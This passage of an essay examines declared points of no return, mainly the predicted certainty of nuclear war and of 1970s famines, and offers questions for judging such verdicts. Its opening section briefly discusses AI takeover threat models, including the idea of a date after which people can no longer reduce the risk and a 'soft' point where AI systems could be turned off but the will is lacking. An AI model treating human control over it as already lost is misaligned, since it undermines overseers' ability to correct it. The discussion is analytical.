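# Declared Points of No Return That Proved Reversible

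## What a declared point of no return is, and how to judge one

A point of no return is the moment after which no available action can prevent or undo an outcome. People have declared such points for nuclear war, famine in the 1970s, dying forests, Lake Erie, the ozone layer, the climate, polar ice, missing species and patients in a coma. Some of the outcomes never came, some came late, and some came and then receded. Similar declarations are now made about artificial intelligence (AI), and the older ones help show what to ask about them.

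Suppose a town owes its bondholders $12 million on 1 June and has $4 million in the bank. In January the treasurer might tell the council that the town will default unless it sells the waterworks, that it will probably default, or that it will default whatever the council does. These are very different claims, though a newspaper could print the same headline over all three.

The remark about the waterworks is a conditional warning, a statement that an outcome will follow unless someone takes a named action. The remark with "probably" is a forecast, which already includes a guess about how the council will behave. The treasurer may think default likely only because the council has avoided every hard vote for ten years. The remark with "whatever the council does" is an irreversibility verdict, a public statement that nothing anyone does now can change the outcome.

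A little notation makes the difference exact. Let P(D | a) be the probability of default if the council takes action a.

- Conditional warning: P(D | a) is high if the council does nothing, and low for the action the treasurer names.
- Forecast: the average of P(D | a), weighted by how likely the council is to take each action, is high.
- Irreversibility verdict: P(D | a) is close to 1 for every action a that remains open.

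So a forecast of 95% can be sound even if a perfect remedy exists, as long as nobody is likely to use it. A verdict covers every open action, so a single action that works refutes it, even one the treasurer forgot to list.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a related distinction. According to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he accepted predictions of the form "if you want A, do B", which anyone can test by doing B, but condemned historical prophecies of the form "A will happen". A declared point of no return can also be tested, but only if someone keeps trying to prevent the outcome after being told it is pointless.

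The claim that the future is fixed is also not enough to support a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* defines fatalism as the view that the future is inevitable and that we are powerless to shape it. The ancient "idle argument" was roughly that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover with or without a doctor, and if you are fated not to, no doctor will help, so there is no point in calling one. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) recounts a good reply from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, that precautions may be what saves you, in which case they were fated too. Even a fixed future can depend on what people do, so whoever issues a verdict has to show that none of the available actions would change the outcome.

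### What a verdict has to specify

Checking a declared point of no return requires knowing the outcome, the date, the options the speaker rules out, and the reason those options are gone.

The predicted outcome has to be one that an opponent would also recognise, such as "the town will miss its payment". "The town is finished" does not qualify, because people who expect ruin will find signs of it. King and Mertens (2023) give a classroom example in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*. A teacher who expects a student to "succeed" can make that true by grading generously, but has hardly any room to do so if the prediction is that the student will answer at least forty of fifty multiple-choice questions correctly.

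The last day to prevent an event usually comes before the event itself, and the two dates are easy to confuse. If selling the waterworks takes sixty days and the default would come on 1 June, that option closes on 2 April. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the date that matters for planning is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which may be years before the takeover. Kokotajlo allowed that this loss might also be gradual, with no single date.

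A claim that damage is permanent also needs a time span. The glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), *Annex VII*, defines a disturbed state as irreversible "on a given time scale" if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. The same damage can therefore be irreversible over twenty years and reversible over centuries. The definition covers only natural recovery, so people may still be able to repair damage that is irreversible in the IPCC's sense.

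A claim that something has passed a point of no return depends mostly on its list of options. A reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that a point of no return makes sense only relative to a class of interventions, and gave the example of a falling ball. The last moment at which the ball can be stopped from hitting the ground depends on the net. Ignoring air resistance, a dropped ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so a net that can hold it at up to 19.6 metres per second can stop it during the first two seconds. A net that can hold it at up to 29.4 moves the point of no return to three seconds, though the fall is the same. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that the post had tied the idea to a "we", a group with some present influence to lose. That seems right, but it means that any verdict has to name its "we". The phrase "whatever the council does", for example, leaves out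 the state government, which might lend the town the money.

The next thing to judge is the reason given for saying the options are gone. A common mistake is to treat crossing a threshold as final. *Target atmospheric CO2* (Hansen et al., 2008) distinguishes a "tipping level" from a "point of no return". The tipping level is the amount of pressure on the climate that leads to a given consequence if it lasts long enough. The point of no return is a state of the climate beyond which the consequence follows even if the pressure falls. The world can pass the tipping level for a while and still come back, because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly. The paper adds that points of no return are inherently hard to define, because the dynamics are nonlinear, and that the tipping level is easier to assess. A speaker may therefore have good evidence for a tipping level but much weaker evidence for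 a point of no return.

There can still be time to act after a collapse has visibly begun. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016), a mathematical study of systems whose environment changes while they are tipping, uses the example of a yeast population that is regularly diluted. The population is past saving only some time after it starts to crash. Until then, adding enough yeast cells quickly enough restores its growth.

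A point of no return may be declared because people are unwilling to turn back, even if they still could. The online essay *AI timelines and points of no return* describes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn AI systems off but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. One commenter replied that political will comes and goes, so its absence today is hardly a point of no return. The author answered that the claim was about a lasting condition, in which institutions have become so captive that no independent will to govern is left. Both positions are coherent, but the second needs evidence that the condition will last, which a description of present politics does not provide.

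### How a verdict can fail

A reversal takes place when, after the verdict, someone prevents the declared outcome or the damage substantially recovers. Verdicts can fail without any reversal, though, and it matters a good deal which way they fail. The treasurer's "whatever the council does" could come to grief as follows:

1. The danger was misdiagnosed. The treasurer had included an $8 million bond that the town repaid years ago.
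2. A remedy was already available. An old statute entitles the town to an emergency loan, and nobody in the office knew about it.
3. A new remedy appeared. In March the state legislature sets up a scheme to refinance town debts.
4. The delay before recovery was mistaken for permanence. The town defaults and, so everyone hears, will never borrow again. Eleven years later it borrows at ordinary rates.
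5. The risk was real and did not materialise, by luck. The price of copper doubles in May, and royalties from a local mine cover the gap.

A sixth result is that the outcome is only postponed. The bondholders agree to wait a year, and the town is no richer than before.

In the misdiagnosis case, there was never anything to reverse. The forgotten statute and the new scheme both led to real reversals, but the treasurer could have looked up the statute, whereas the law behind the new scheme did not exist yet. The treasurer can be excused for not foreseeing that law, but the verdict was still wrong, because anyone who declares an outcome irreversible is also predicting, usually without saying so, that nobody will invent or enact a remedy in time. Real cases tend to combine several of these results.

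The lucky escape and the postponement refute the claim that default on 1 June was certain, but they do not show that the town was safe. A treasurer who had said "probably" could have judged the odds correctly even though the copper price then rose. Suppose an observer thought it equally likely that the town's finances were sound, with no chance of default, or shaky, with a 70% chance of default each year. The observer's overall estimate for the first year is 35%. After one year without a default, the probability that the finances are shaky drops from 50% to about 23%, and the estimate for the next year drops to about 16%, which is much lower but still far from zero. The philosopher Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, says of a catastrophe that people have prevented that it will forever remain true that it could have taken place. The same holds for a catastrophe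 that failed to happen without anyone preventing it.

Postponement is harder to recognise, because on 2 June it looks just like a rescue. A reader can tell them apart by checking whether the cause has gone. Postponement leaves the debt in place, but the extra year is still worth having because a remedy may turn up in that time.

### When the announcement changes the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton observed that predictions about people can affect what they do, unlike predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a solvent bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. He also described two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable", answer each other's defensive moves with more arms, and so help to bring the war about. In a footnote he named the opposite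 case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it does not come true.

A self-defeating warning is one that proves false because people acted on it. Dupuy quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas in defence of those who give such warnings: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." Strictly speaking, though, many of them were right. If the treasurer says that the town will default unless it sells the waterworks, and the council sells, the warning was still correct, because it predicted a default only if the council didn't sell. Dupuy similarly says that an announcement meant to avert a disaster describes what the future would have been without preventive measures.

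This defence does not apply to verdicts. If the treasurer says nothing can help, and the alarmed council then finds something that does, the announcement was false when the treasurer made it, even if it did good.

Dupuy's explanation for why someone would phrase a warning as a verdict is that people find a catastrophe credible only once they see it as part of a fixed future. He illustrates this with a parable from the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of being ignored, dresses in mourning and tells the crowd that they are the dead, drowned in a flood that happened "tomorrow". That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, "so that it may become false". The risk is that, while some listeners will act on such a warning, others will conclude that acting is useless.

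When the second group prevails, the verdict can be self-fulfilling, coming true because people who believed it stopped trying. Suppose the town could have refinanced, but the lenders heard the treasurer and stopped returning calls, so the town defaulted. King and Mertens would call this prophecy "transformative", because the town would not have defaulted without it. If the mine had been about to close, and that would have made the town default anyway, they would call the prophecy "operative". The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, because you would have to know what would have happened if nobody had believed the prediction.

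Self-fulfilling verdicts also spoil the evidence that would show whether they were right. King and Mertens imagine police captains who receive forecasts of crime hotspots from software that, unknown to them, has a bug and is producing nearly random output. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places. More officers record more crime, so the forecasts look accurate and the captain trusts them more. King and Mertens call this "errors without error signals". Another captain only rotates different officers through the same places, sees that crime there is no higher than elsewhere, and starts looking for the fault. When a verdict leads people to give up, they too may see no sign that it was wrong, and each apparent success makes the next verdict more believable.

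### Five questions to put to a verdict

These distinctions suggest an order in which to examine a declared point of no return.

1. What exactly was declared? The certainty of nuclear war is the test case. Many supposed verdicts turn out on inspection to be conditional warnings or forecasts, and the failure of a verdict that nobody issued teaches nothing.
2. Which assumption made it final? Somewhere there is a premise that closes off the options, for instance that no new remedy will arrive in time. The famines declared unavoidable in the 1970s are the place to look for it.
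3. Was the diagnosis right? Dying forests and Lake Erie show why one has to separate a danger that was never as described from a danger that people removed. Only the second is evidence that rescue works.
4. Is this delay or permanence? Ozone, warming and polar ice recover, where they recover at all, on very different time scales, and the answer depends on the span that the speaker had in mind.
5. Would giving up hide the error? If acting on the verdict produces the outcome or ends the search for contrary evidence, then a lack of counterexamples counts for little. Missing species and comatose patients raise this problem.

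Good answers to all five questions still don't settle how much the record of past verdicts should count against a new one. The natural starting point is a base rate, meaning how often claims of a given kind have turned out true, but the record is biased in more than one direction. Self-fulfilling verdicts count as successes. Heeded warnings count as false alarms if people forget the condition attached to them. The record is also subject to a bias called observer selection, because some outcomes, such as human extinction, would leave nobody to record that the verdict was correct.

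The harm a mistake would do also matters, and it depends on the kind of mistake. If the treasurer wrongly declares default certain in January, the council may drop a sale that would have saved the town. If default is certain but the treasurer waits until May to say so, the council may spend its last $4 million on lawyers and consultants instead of on keeping the clinic open.

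## Establish exactly what was declared: the certainty of nuclear war

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a chemist and spent twenty years as a government official, is often quoted as having declared nuclear war certain. The economist Thomas Schelling recounted the declaration at the start of his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). According to Schelling, Snow said on the front page of the New York Times in 1960 that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their armaments, and nobody seemed to find this extravagant. Schelling noted that more than four decades had since passed without a nuclear war.

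Schelling's account, which makes Snow sound badly wrong, relies on his memory of a newspaper report. Snow's own text differs from that report in important ways.

### Snow's either-or

In his address *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow argued that scientists have a duty to tell the public what they know. He said they knew that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with nuclear weapons in perhaps six years. They also knew that if enough states made enough of these weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness, "with the certainty of statistical truth".

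Snow then gave the audience an "either-or". The "either" was "acceptance of a restriction of nuclear armaments", which would begin, "just as a token", with an agreement to stop nuclear tests. Snow admitted that this had dangers and would not give the United States the 99.9% security it had been asking for. The "or" was "not a risk but a certainty". Without an agreement on tests, Snow said, the arms race would accelerate and other countries would join it. China and several other states would have a stock of bombs in six years at most. Snow predicted that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

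This warning is conditional, though extreme. In the notation used for the indebted town, P(D | a) is 1 if nobody restricts the weapons and lower if they do. Snow called the lower probability a "finite risk" and wanted the audience to choose it over the certainty, a choice that would make no sense if disaster were coming either way.

Schelling's version keeps Snow's conditional form but changes both the prediction and the condition. The words "mathematical certainty" are not in the text of the address and may be the newspaper's. Snow predicted that bombs would go off, and one accident at an airfield would have fulfilled that prediction, but Schelling had him predicting thermonuclear war. Snow asked for a restriction that would start with a token step, which Schelling remembered as a demand for drastic reductions. Levine, a colleague of Schelling's at the University of Maryland, wrote on a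 blog that Snow had wanted the superpowers to disarm "completely and immediately". By 2006, in *Nuclear Deterrence for the Future*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Schelling's own wording had become "drastically disarmed".

Whether Snow was refuted depends on which version of his condition is used. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except underground ones. A defender can cite the address and say that the world chose the "either", or at least took its token first step, so the certainty of war never applied. Under Levine's version, Snow was wrong, because the superpowers obviously did not do what he asked and no war came.

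This defence is only partly convincing, because Snow's reasoning was about the number of weapons as well as the number of states that had them, and the superpowers' arsenals went on growing for two decades after the treaty. If a large stock of bombs made explosions certain, a partial test ban should not have prevented them. Events did differ from Snow's "or" in the number of states with bombs. He expected China and several others to have them by 1966, but only China tested its first bomb in those years. Schelling wrote in 2006 that the world had done far better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than anybody had anticipated forty or fifty years before.

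### Russell's missing fourth outcome

The philosopher Bertrand Russell began his essay *The Future of Mankind* (1950) by predicting that, unless something "unforeseeable" happened, one of three things would come about by 2000. Human life would end, mankind would relapse into barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government would hold all the major weapons.

Russell's third outcome offered a way to avoid nuclear war, so he did not declare war certain. He did claim, in effect, that a world of separate, nuclear-armed states could not last fifty years, whatever those states did to manage their rivalry. *Quiet Cataclysm* (1995), by the political scientist John Mueller, collects similar predictions. One is by the writer Jonathan Schell, who expected in 1982 that people would soon either sink into a "final coma" or rid the earth of nuclear weapons.

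The word "unforeseeable" makes Russell's claim harder to test, because the prediction cannot fail if any failure counts as proof that something unforeseeable happened. A fairer reading is that the exception covers only events that a sensible person in 1950 could not have thought of. An UnHerd article (2021) considers ten possible explanations for Russell's mistake, including divine providence, the collapse of communism, nuclear arsenals being too much bother for most countries, and people's general tendency to muddle through. The article also questions whether muddling through was unforeseeable in 1950. It can hardly have been, since the world was already doing it. Russell must have considered it and ruled it out, so the exception does not excuse his mistake.

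### One real verdict and one that a quoter made

Most of the nuclear-age warnings in Mueller's collection are conditional. Albert Einstein wrote in 1950 that we were doomed unless we could soon abolish the mutual fear of aggression. The strategist Herman Kahn wrote in 1961 that without more serious thought, the world would suffer a cataclysm before 2000, and perhaps even before 1965. H. G. Wells wrote without conditions in 1945 that the end of "everything we call life" was close at hand and "cannot be evaded", but he didn't give a cause in that sentence.

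Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the modern academic study of international relations, gave the clearest verdict on nuclear war. Mueller quotes him as saying in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war, and adding, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." The quotation comes from a 1985 book by the lawyer Francis Boyle, a former student of Morgenthau's. Boyle told the story again in Scoop's *2011*, an article on humanity's prospects. On 10 November 1979 he visited Morgenthau, who was seriously ill, at home in Manhattan, and after an hour asked him about the future of international relations. Morgenthau replied with the sentences that Mueller quotes. He added that the SALT II arms treaty was important for the present but could not stop the momentum in the long run, and that he did not expect to live to see the war but was afraid Boyle might.

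The only evidence for this remark is Boyle's report of a private conversation with Morgenthau, which he published after Morgenthau had died. But Boyle heard the remark himself, gave the exact date, and repeated in 2011 the wording that Mueller had quoted from the 1985 book. That is enough to report it as what Boyle heard, but not as a position that Morgenthau chose to publish and defend.

Morgenthau was certain of nuclear war because he thought the international system was "too unstable to survive for long". The system of 1979 did end between 1988 and 1991, when the Soviet Union gave up eastern Europe and then fell apart. Mueller stresses that the great powers settled their main disputes with hardly a shot fired. Morgenthau may have been right that the system was unstable, but he was wrong to assume that it could end only in war.

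Boyle treated Morgenthau's prediction as a warning and called for a concerted attempt to "head-off" the outcome, rather than concluding that effort was pointless. The official text of President Jimmy Carter's *Farewell Address to the Nation*, from January 1981, says that as the superpowers' arsenals grew and other governments acquired the weapons, "it may only be a matter of time" before someone used them, whether by miscalculation or out of greed, desperation or madness. That October, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gave a televised lecture on why people were not resisting the arms race. *Four Minutes to Midnight* (Humphrey, 1981) makes Carter's warning more certain, quoting him as saying "It is now only a matter of time".

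The transcript of the broadcast, *President Jimmy Carter's Farewell Address*, also has "may", so Carter did not misspeak. A journalist quoted the line correctly that same month in The Christian Science Monitor's *Presidential speeches*, so the right wording was not hard to find. Humphrey removed "may", added "now", and left off the opening clause about growing arsenals and new nuclear states. That clause mattered because it tied the danger to two trends that governments could change. These changes make Carter seem to say that war was on its way, when he had said only that it might be.

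There is no reason to think Humphrey left out the "may" deliberately. It was an odd slip for that lecture, though, because Humphrey was worried about helplessness, and an audience inclined to do nothing needed to hear the word. Humphrey cited a magazine poll in which 70% of people said they were worried about nuclear weapons, and nine in ten of those either thought nothing could be done or were unwilling to do anything.

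### Accidents and decisions

Snow inferred from the large number of bombs that some would certainly explode, and the popular version of his claim went further and inferred war from the explosions. A few months before Snow's address, Schelling (1960) had examined that last step in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. He complained that the public had left the subject of accidental war to novelists, and wrote that it is easy to imagine an accident but harder to trace how it leads to war. He concluded that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war."

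Suppose a radar operator sees what might be incoming missiles. If an attack would destroy the country's bombers and missiles, its leaders have only minutes to launch them. The enemy knows this and expects them to act hastily, so it has a reason to strike first, which gives the leaders another reason to hurry. But if enough weapons would survive an attack, because they are in submarines or hardened silos, the leaders can wait and find out whether the alarm is real. Because the enemy knows they can wait, it can wait too.

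A military system can be prone to accidents without being prone to accidental war. Schelling's example was keeping some bombers in the air at all times, which might well lead to more accidents but also removes the pressure to act on an ambiguous warning.

This adds an option that Snow's either-or left out. Governments could lower the risk by making their forces more secure, which might cost more money and even require more weapons. Schelling admitted that this conflicts with the case for disarmament, since fewer weapons should mean fewer accidents, but a small, vulnerable force makes both sides nervous. He did not claim that the danger was low, and he gave no odds, but he showed that it depended on things people could change, which is enough to undercut a claim of certainty.

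### What 81 years without a nuclear war rule out

A generous reading of Snow's certainty is a 99% chance of war within ten years, since true certainty would be 100%. The annual hazard, h, is the probability that war breaks out in a given year if it has not already happened. If h stays constant, the chance of getting through n years without a war is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting (1 − h)¹⁰ equal to 0.01 gives an annual hazard of about 37%.

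From 1945 to 2026 is 81 years. The chance of so long a peace depends heavily on the hazard:

| Annual hazard | Chance of 10 years without nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1% | effectively zero |
| 10% | 35% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 74% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 92% |

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war rule out an annual hazard of 37%, but not one of 1%, which would still add up to a frightening risk over a lifetime. At 1%, the chance of going that long without a war would have been nearly even. The record is about five times as likely under a hazard of 1% as under 3%, but only about twice as likely under 0.1% as under 1%. It is therefore good evidence against very high risks but does little to show that the risk is very low, even leaving aside the problem that only survivors can make this calculation.

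The past 81 years without a nuclear war put an upper limit on its annual probability. If that probability had been constant and above about 3.6%, the chance of going 81 years without a war would have been less than one in twenty. Modern Diplomacy's *On A Darkling Plain* (2025) contains the objection that nobody can estimate the probability scientifically because no genuine nuclear war has ever happened. That objection is too strong, but a lower limit does require other evidence.

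Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, has tried to supply both. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, put the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1% a year, meaning between a third of a per cent and 3%. His argument against 10% a year is like the one above. At that rate we would expect six wars in sixty years, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 400.

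Hellman used the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States confronted the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles in Cuba, to rule out an annual risk of 0.1%. He put the chance that a crisis like that would escalate to full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%, and assumed one such crisis about every sixty years. An annual risk of 0.1% would mean surviving for about 1,000 years on average, and so getting through ten to twenty of these crises. Hellman thought it imprudent to expect that.

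The lower limit is less well supported than the upper one. A 10% risk every sixty years averages 0.17% a year, so reaching 1% requires assuming either that the Cuban crisis was much more dangerous than that or that lesser crises added a good deal of risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even. Taken at face value, those odds give 0.6% to 0.8% a year if one such crisis occurs every sixty years.

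Hellman also thought the war in Ukraine had raised the risk of nuclear war to one in six for each year it lasted, the same odds as one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Three years later, the fighting continued and nobody had used a nuclear weapon. Even if Hellman was right, there was a 58% chance of getting through three years without a nuclear war, so this is only weak evidence against his estimate.

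In a 2012 letter to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the astronomer Martin Rees compared the Cold War to Russian roulette with one or two bullets, odds of one in six or one in three. He wrote that he would not have accepted even a one-in-six risk to avoid a certain Soviet invasion of western Europe. Spread over the 44 years from 1947 to 1991, those odds come to about 0.4% and 0.9% a year. Rees did not present them as a calculation, but the annual figures fall within Hellman's range. People can be wrong to take a gamble even if they survive it, as they probably would at one in six.

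### Close calls

In the table above, 1962 counts as a year of peace like any other. Close calls are evidence because they show how dangerous some of the peaceful years were.

The people managing the Cuban crisis disagreed widely about the danger. Hellman reports that one of Kennedy's advisers, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange, and that another, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at one in a hundred. These low estimates left out two of the most likely routes to disaster. None of the Americans knew that each of the three Soviet submarines their destroyers attacked was carrying a nuclear torpedo. Members of one crew later claimed that their captain had ordered theirs armed. The advisers who wanted to invade Cuba also didn't know that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

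On 9 November 1979, the day before Morgenthau's conversation with Boyle, a false alarm led to a 3 a.m. call to the president's National Security Advisor. In 1983 a Soviet system warned of an American attack, and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, realised that the warning was false. *The Present Danger*, an article from the Cold War, cites a count of nineteen incidents between 1946 and 1973 that involved American strategic nuclear forces. Many of them may have come nowhere near causing a war. But if each had carried a 1% chance of war, the chance of at least one war would have been about 17%.

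Good decisions seem to explain only part of why these incidents did not lead to nuclear war. Petrov made the right decision when faced with a false alarm, and Schelling had said that decisions were what mattered. If people reliably decide well, a long list of close calls is a reassuring list of successes. But in the Cuban crisis, leaders in Washington could not manage the danger from the submarines because they did not know about it. Rees quotes Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, as saying that Kennedy and the Soviet leader Khrushchev were "lucky as well as wise".

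The political scientist Matthew Rendall doesn't think one has to choose between skill and luck. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022), he compares avoiding nuclear war to flying safely. Passengers who land safely credit the pilot and the engineers, and they are mostly right, but planes do sometimes crash, so luck plays a small part in every safe landing. An airline that keeps flying cannot count on that luck for ever.

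### Averted, or only not yet

This is at most a partial reversal. Snow's ten years ran out, so his prediction failed. Morgenthau and Carter set no date, and what they feared could still happen because the weapons still exist.

Mueller would say that there was little to reverse. He argues that both sides were so averse to risk that a direct war between them was never a real prospect, and that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the course of the Cold War. On that view, those who declared nuclear war certain were mistaken from the start. His account fits the peaceful end of the Cold War well and may be right about what leaders wanted, but it does less to rule out the risk of a war that neither side wanted.

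Schelling gives more credit to prevention in his history. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that they must somehow "remove the taboo" on using nuclear weapons. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them against military targets as one would use a bullet. But in 1964 President Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", and spoke of nineteen "peril-filled years" in which no nation had used one. NATO and the Soviet Union both spent heavily on conventional forces, which made sense only if a war in Europe might stay non-nuclear. The Soviet Union later lost a war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. In Schelling's account, people had built up this restraint, and each year of it made the next use harder to contemplate.

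Hellman writes that "On our current path, nuclear war is inevitable", and Rendall writes that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is all but inevitable, given enough time. Both claims are conditional on nothing fundamental changing, so they are warnings, and a careful quotation would include the condition. The mathematics also depends on it. If the risk of war stays at 1% a year, the chance of eventual war approaches 100%. But if the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by 3% of its value each year, the chance that war ever comes is only about 28%.

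The real disagreement is therefore whether the hazard is shrinking. The taboo is a reason to think it might be, though Schelling warned that some new nuclear states may not share the taboo, and he did not know whether it could recover if anyone broke it. Rendall thinks a long quiet period pushes the other way, because people take it as proof that existing practice is safe. NASA officials did this before Challenger was destroyed, when many successful flights had made them nonchalant about small flaws in the space shuttle.

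## Find the assumption that makes the outcome final: famine in the 1970s

Eight years after warning that nuclear bombs would go off, C. P. Snow gave a lecture warning of famine. By then other writers had gone further and announced that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Their forecasts have become the stock example of a failed prophecy, and sceptics cite them against warnings about AI. These writers were right about much of what they believed about population and land, but their main mistake was about how soon farmers could grow more on each hectare.

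### What each author declared

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired State Department official, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They expected a "Time of Famines" to be seriously in evidence by 1975, according to *A Matter of Fertility*, a review of the book by the statistician Trumbo. Another review, the World Socialist Movement's *Threat of Famine*, reports that they saw no prospect of averting "prolonged famines involving billions of people". That figure counts everyone affected, and the number of deaths could be far smaller.

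The Paddocks thought American grain could help some nations survive but would be useless to others, where they considered disaster inevitable. Sending food to those nations was "to throw sand in the ocean", according to a passage from their book quoted in Partridge's *On the Survival of People and Nations* (1980). In January 1970, William Paddock told a Rotary Club that famines were "absolutely inevitable" and would come "sooner or later", as The Milwaukee Journal reported in *World Faces Big Famine, Expert Says* (1970). Because it gave no date, this prediction was much safer than one of famine in 1975.

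The biologist Paul Ehrlich was blunter. The Montreal Gazette's *American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger* (1967) reported his forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death between 1970 and 1985. Five months later, in *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) wrote that this would happen in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". He treated the outcome as irreversible, although he allowed that growing more food could save many lives and win a "stay of execution".

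Those lines come from the prologue. Ehrlich was less sure in the first chapter, where he wrote that the amount of food available tomorrow was "open to debate". The existing misery would last perhaps two more decades if the optimists were right, while massive famines would come "certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were. He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and advised planning on the assumption that they were correct. That forecast, with its sensible advice, would have aged better than the prologue. In the revised edition, the prologue's date became "the 1970s and 1980s".

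Snow gave his lecture, *A State of Siege*, in Fulton, Missouri, in November 1968. Time (1968) quoted him as saying that large-scale famine might begin "perhaps in ten years" and that "many millions of people are going to starve". He expected a major catastrophe before 2000. The rich countries would be surrounded by "a sea of famine" unless, by then, they were transferring large sums to poor countries (perhaps 20% of their national product for 15 years), poor countries were farming more efficiently, and population growth was slowing everywhere. Snow doubted that people would do all this, but he did not call it useless. As in 1960, his warning was conditional, though very darkly worded. The condition was too strict, since aid never came near 20%.

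### How the argument reached certainty

The Paddocks and Ehrlich argued in much the same way:

1. Population in the poor countries would keep growing fast for years. Ehrlich pointed out that about 40% of their people were under fifteen, so the number of parents was bound to rise, and even drastic birth control would take decades to work.
2. There was hardly any new land worth farming. Ehrlich thought that most unfarmed land was too dry or too poor, and that much tropical soil would turn to something like rock if farmers cleared it.
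3. Yields on the existing land would not rise fast enough.
4. Imports could not fill the gap. The hungry countries could not pay for enough grain, only the United States had a history of giving wheat away, and its surpluses had gone.
5. Deaths would therefore bring population back into line with food.

The reasoning is easier to check as a formula:

food per head = (land × yield + imports) ÷ population

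If land and imports cannot grow, yields have to keep up with population. Raymond Ewell, whom Ehrlich quotes as an expert on India, expected the country to add 200 million people in thirteen years. India had roughly 510 million at the time, so yields had to rise by about 39%, or 2.6% a year, to keep food per head constant. Ewell thought India could feed the extra people by 2000 and maybe by 1990, but said "they can't do it by 1980."

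So the disagreement was about whether better farming would come in time. Ewell was nearly right about population, since India added about 180 million people between 1967 and 1980. Without the claim that better farming would come too late, the argument is only a conditional warning that people will starve unless harvests grow by about a third.

Trumbo found this weak point in 1969. He thought it dangerous to assert categorically that no development in agronomy, contraception or any other field would come in time. He also noticed that the Paddocks' graph of food per head plunged after 1965 with no data to support the drop. But he credited them with the awkward observation that scientists who say "something will turn up" usually expect it to come from somebody else's field. The development that did come was in William Paddock's own field.

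### The wheat that was already growing

Traditional wheat grows tall. If a farmer uses a lot of fertiliser, the ears become so heavy that the stalks fall over before harvest, so beyond a certain point more fertiliser is wasted. Semi-dwarf wheat has short, stiff stalks that can carry the extra grain. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug produced such varieties in Mexico using a gene from a Japanese wheat, in a research programme that had begun in 1943 (Borlaug, 1968). Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did something similar for rice.

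The World Food Prize Foundation dates the arrival of the Mexican dwarf wheat in India to 1963 and says that India imported 18,000 tons of the seed in 1966. *Famine 1975!* came out the next year. The Paddocks knew about Borlaug's work and wrote of his efforts in Pakistan that "the overall progress is assured", a line Partridge quotes against them. Ehrlich called the new grains the most promising way to reduce the coming famines and cited an estimate that farmers had planted 16 million acres with them in 1967–68. But he doubted that anyone could know their value until several years had passed, because a new pest or disease might ruin a crop that breeders had tested so briefly.

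That was a reasonable worry, and seed alone would not have been enough. The new varieties needed water and fertiliser, so the first to adopt them were mostly larger farmers with irrigation and credit. Farmers also needed a grain price that made the expense worthwhile. In 1965 the Indian government had set up a commission to recommend grain prices and a corporation to buy grain from farmers, which reduced the risk that a big harvest would leave them with grain they couldn't sell.

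India and Pakistan had record harvests in the spring of 1968, and Ehrlich's book went on sale that May. According to the History News Network, the harvest caught officials so unprepared that they commandeered school buildings and theatres to store the grain.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Agricultural Production* gives the official figures, here in millions of tonnes:

| Year | Wheat | Rice | All foodgrains |
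|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | 12.3 | 39.3 | 89.4 |
| 1965–66 | 10.4 | 30.6 | 72.4 |
| 1966–67 | 11.4 | 30.4 | 74.2 |
| 1967–68 | 16.5 | 37.6 | 95.1 |
| 1968–69 | 18.7 | 39.8 | 94.0 |
| 1969–70 | 20.1 | 40.4 | 99.5 |
| 1970–71 | 23.8 | 42.2 | 108.4 |
| 1971–72 | 26.4 | 43.1 | 105.2 |
| 1972–73 | 24.7 | 39.2 | 97.0 |
| 1975–76 | 28.8 | 48.7 | 121.0 |

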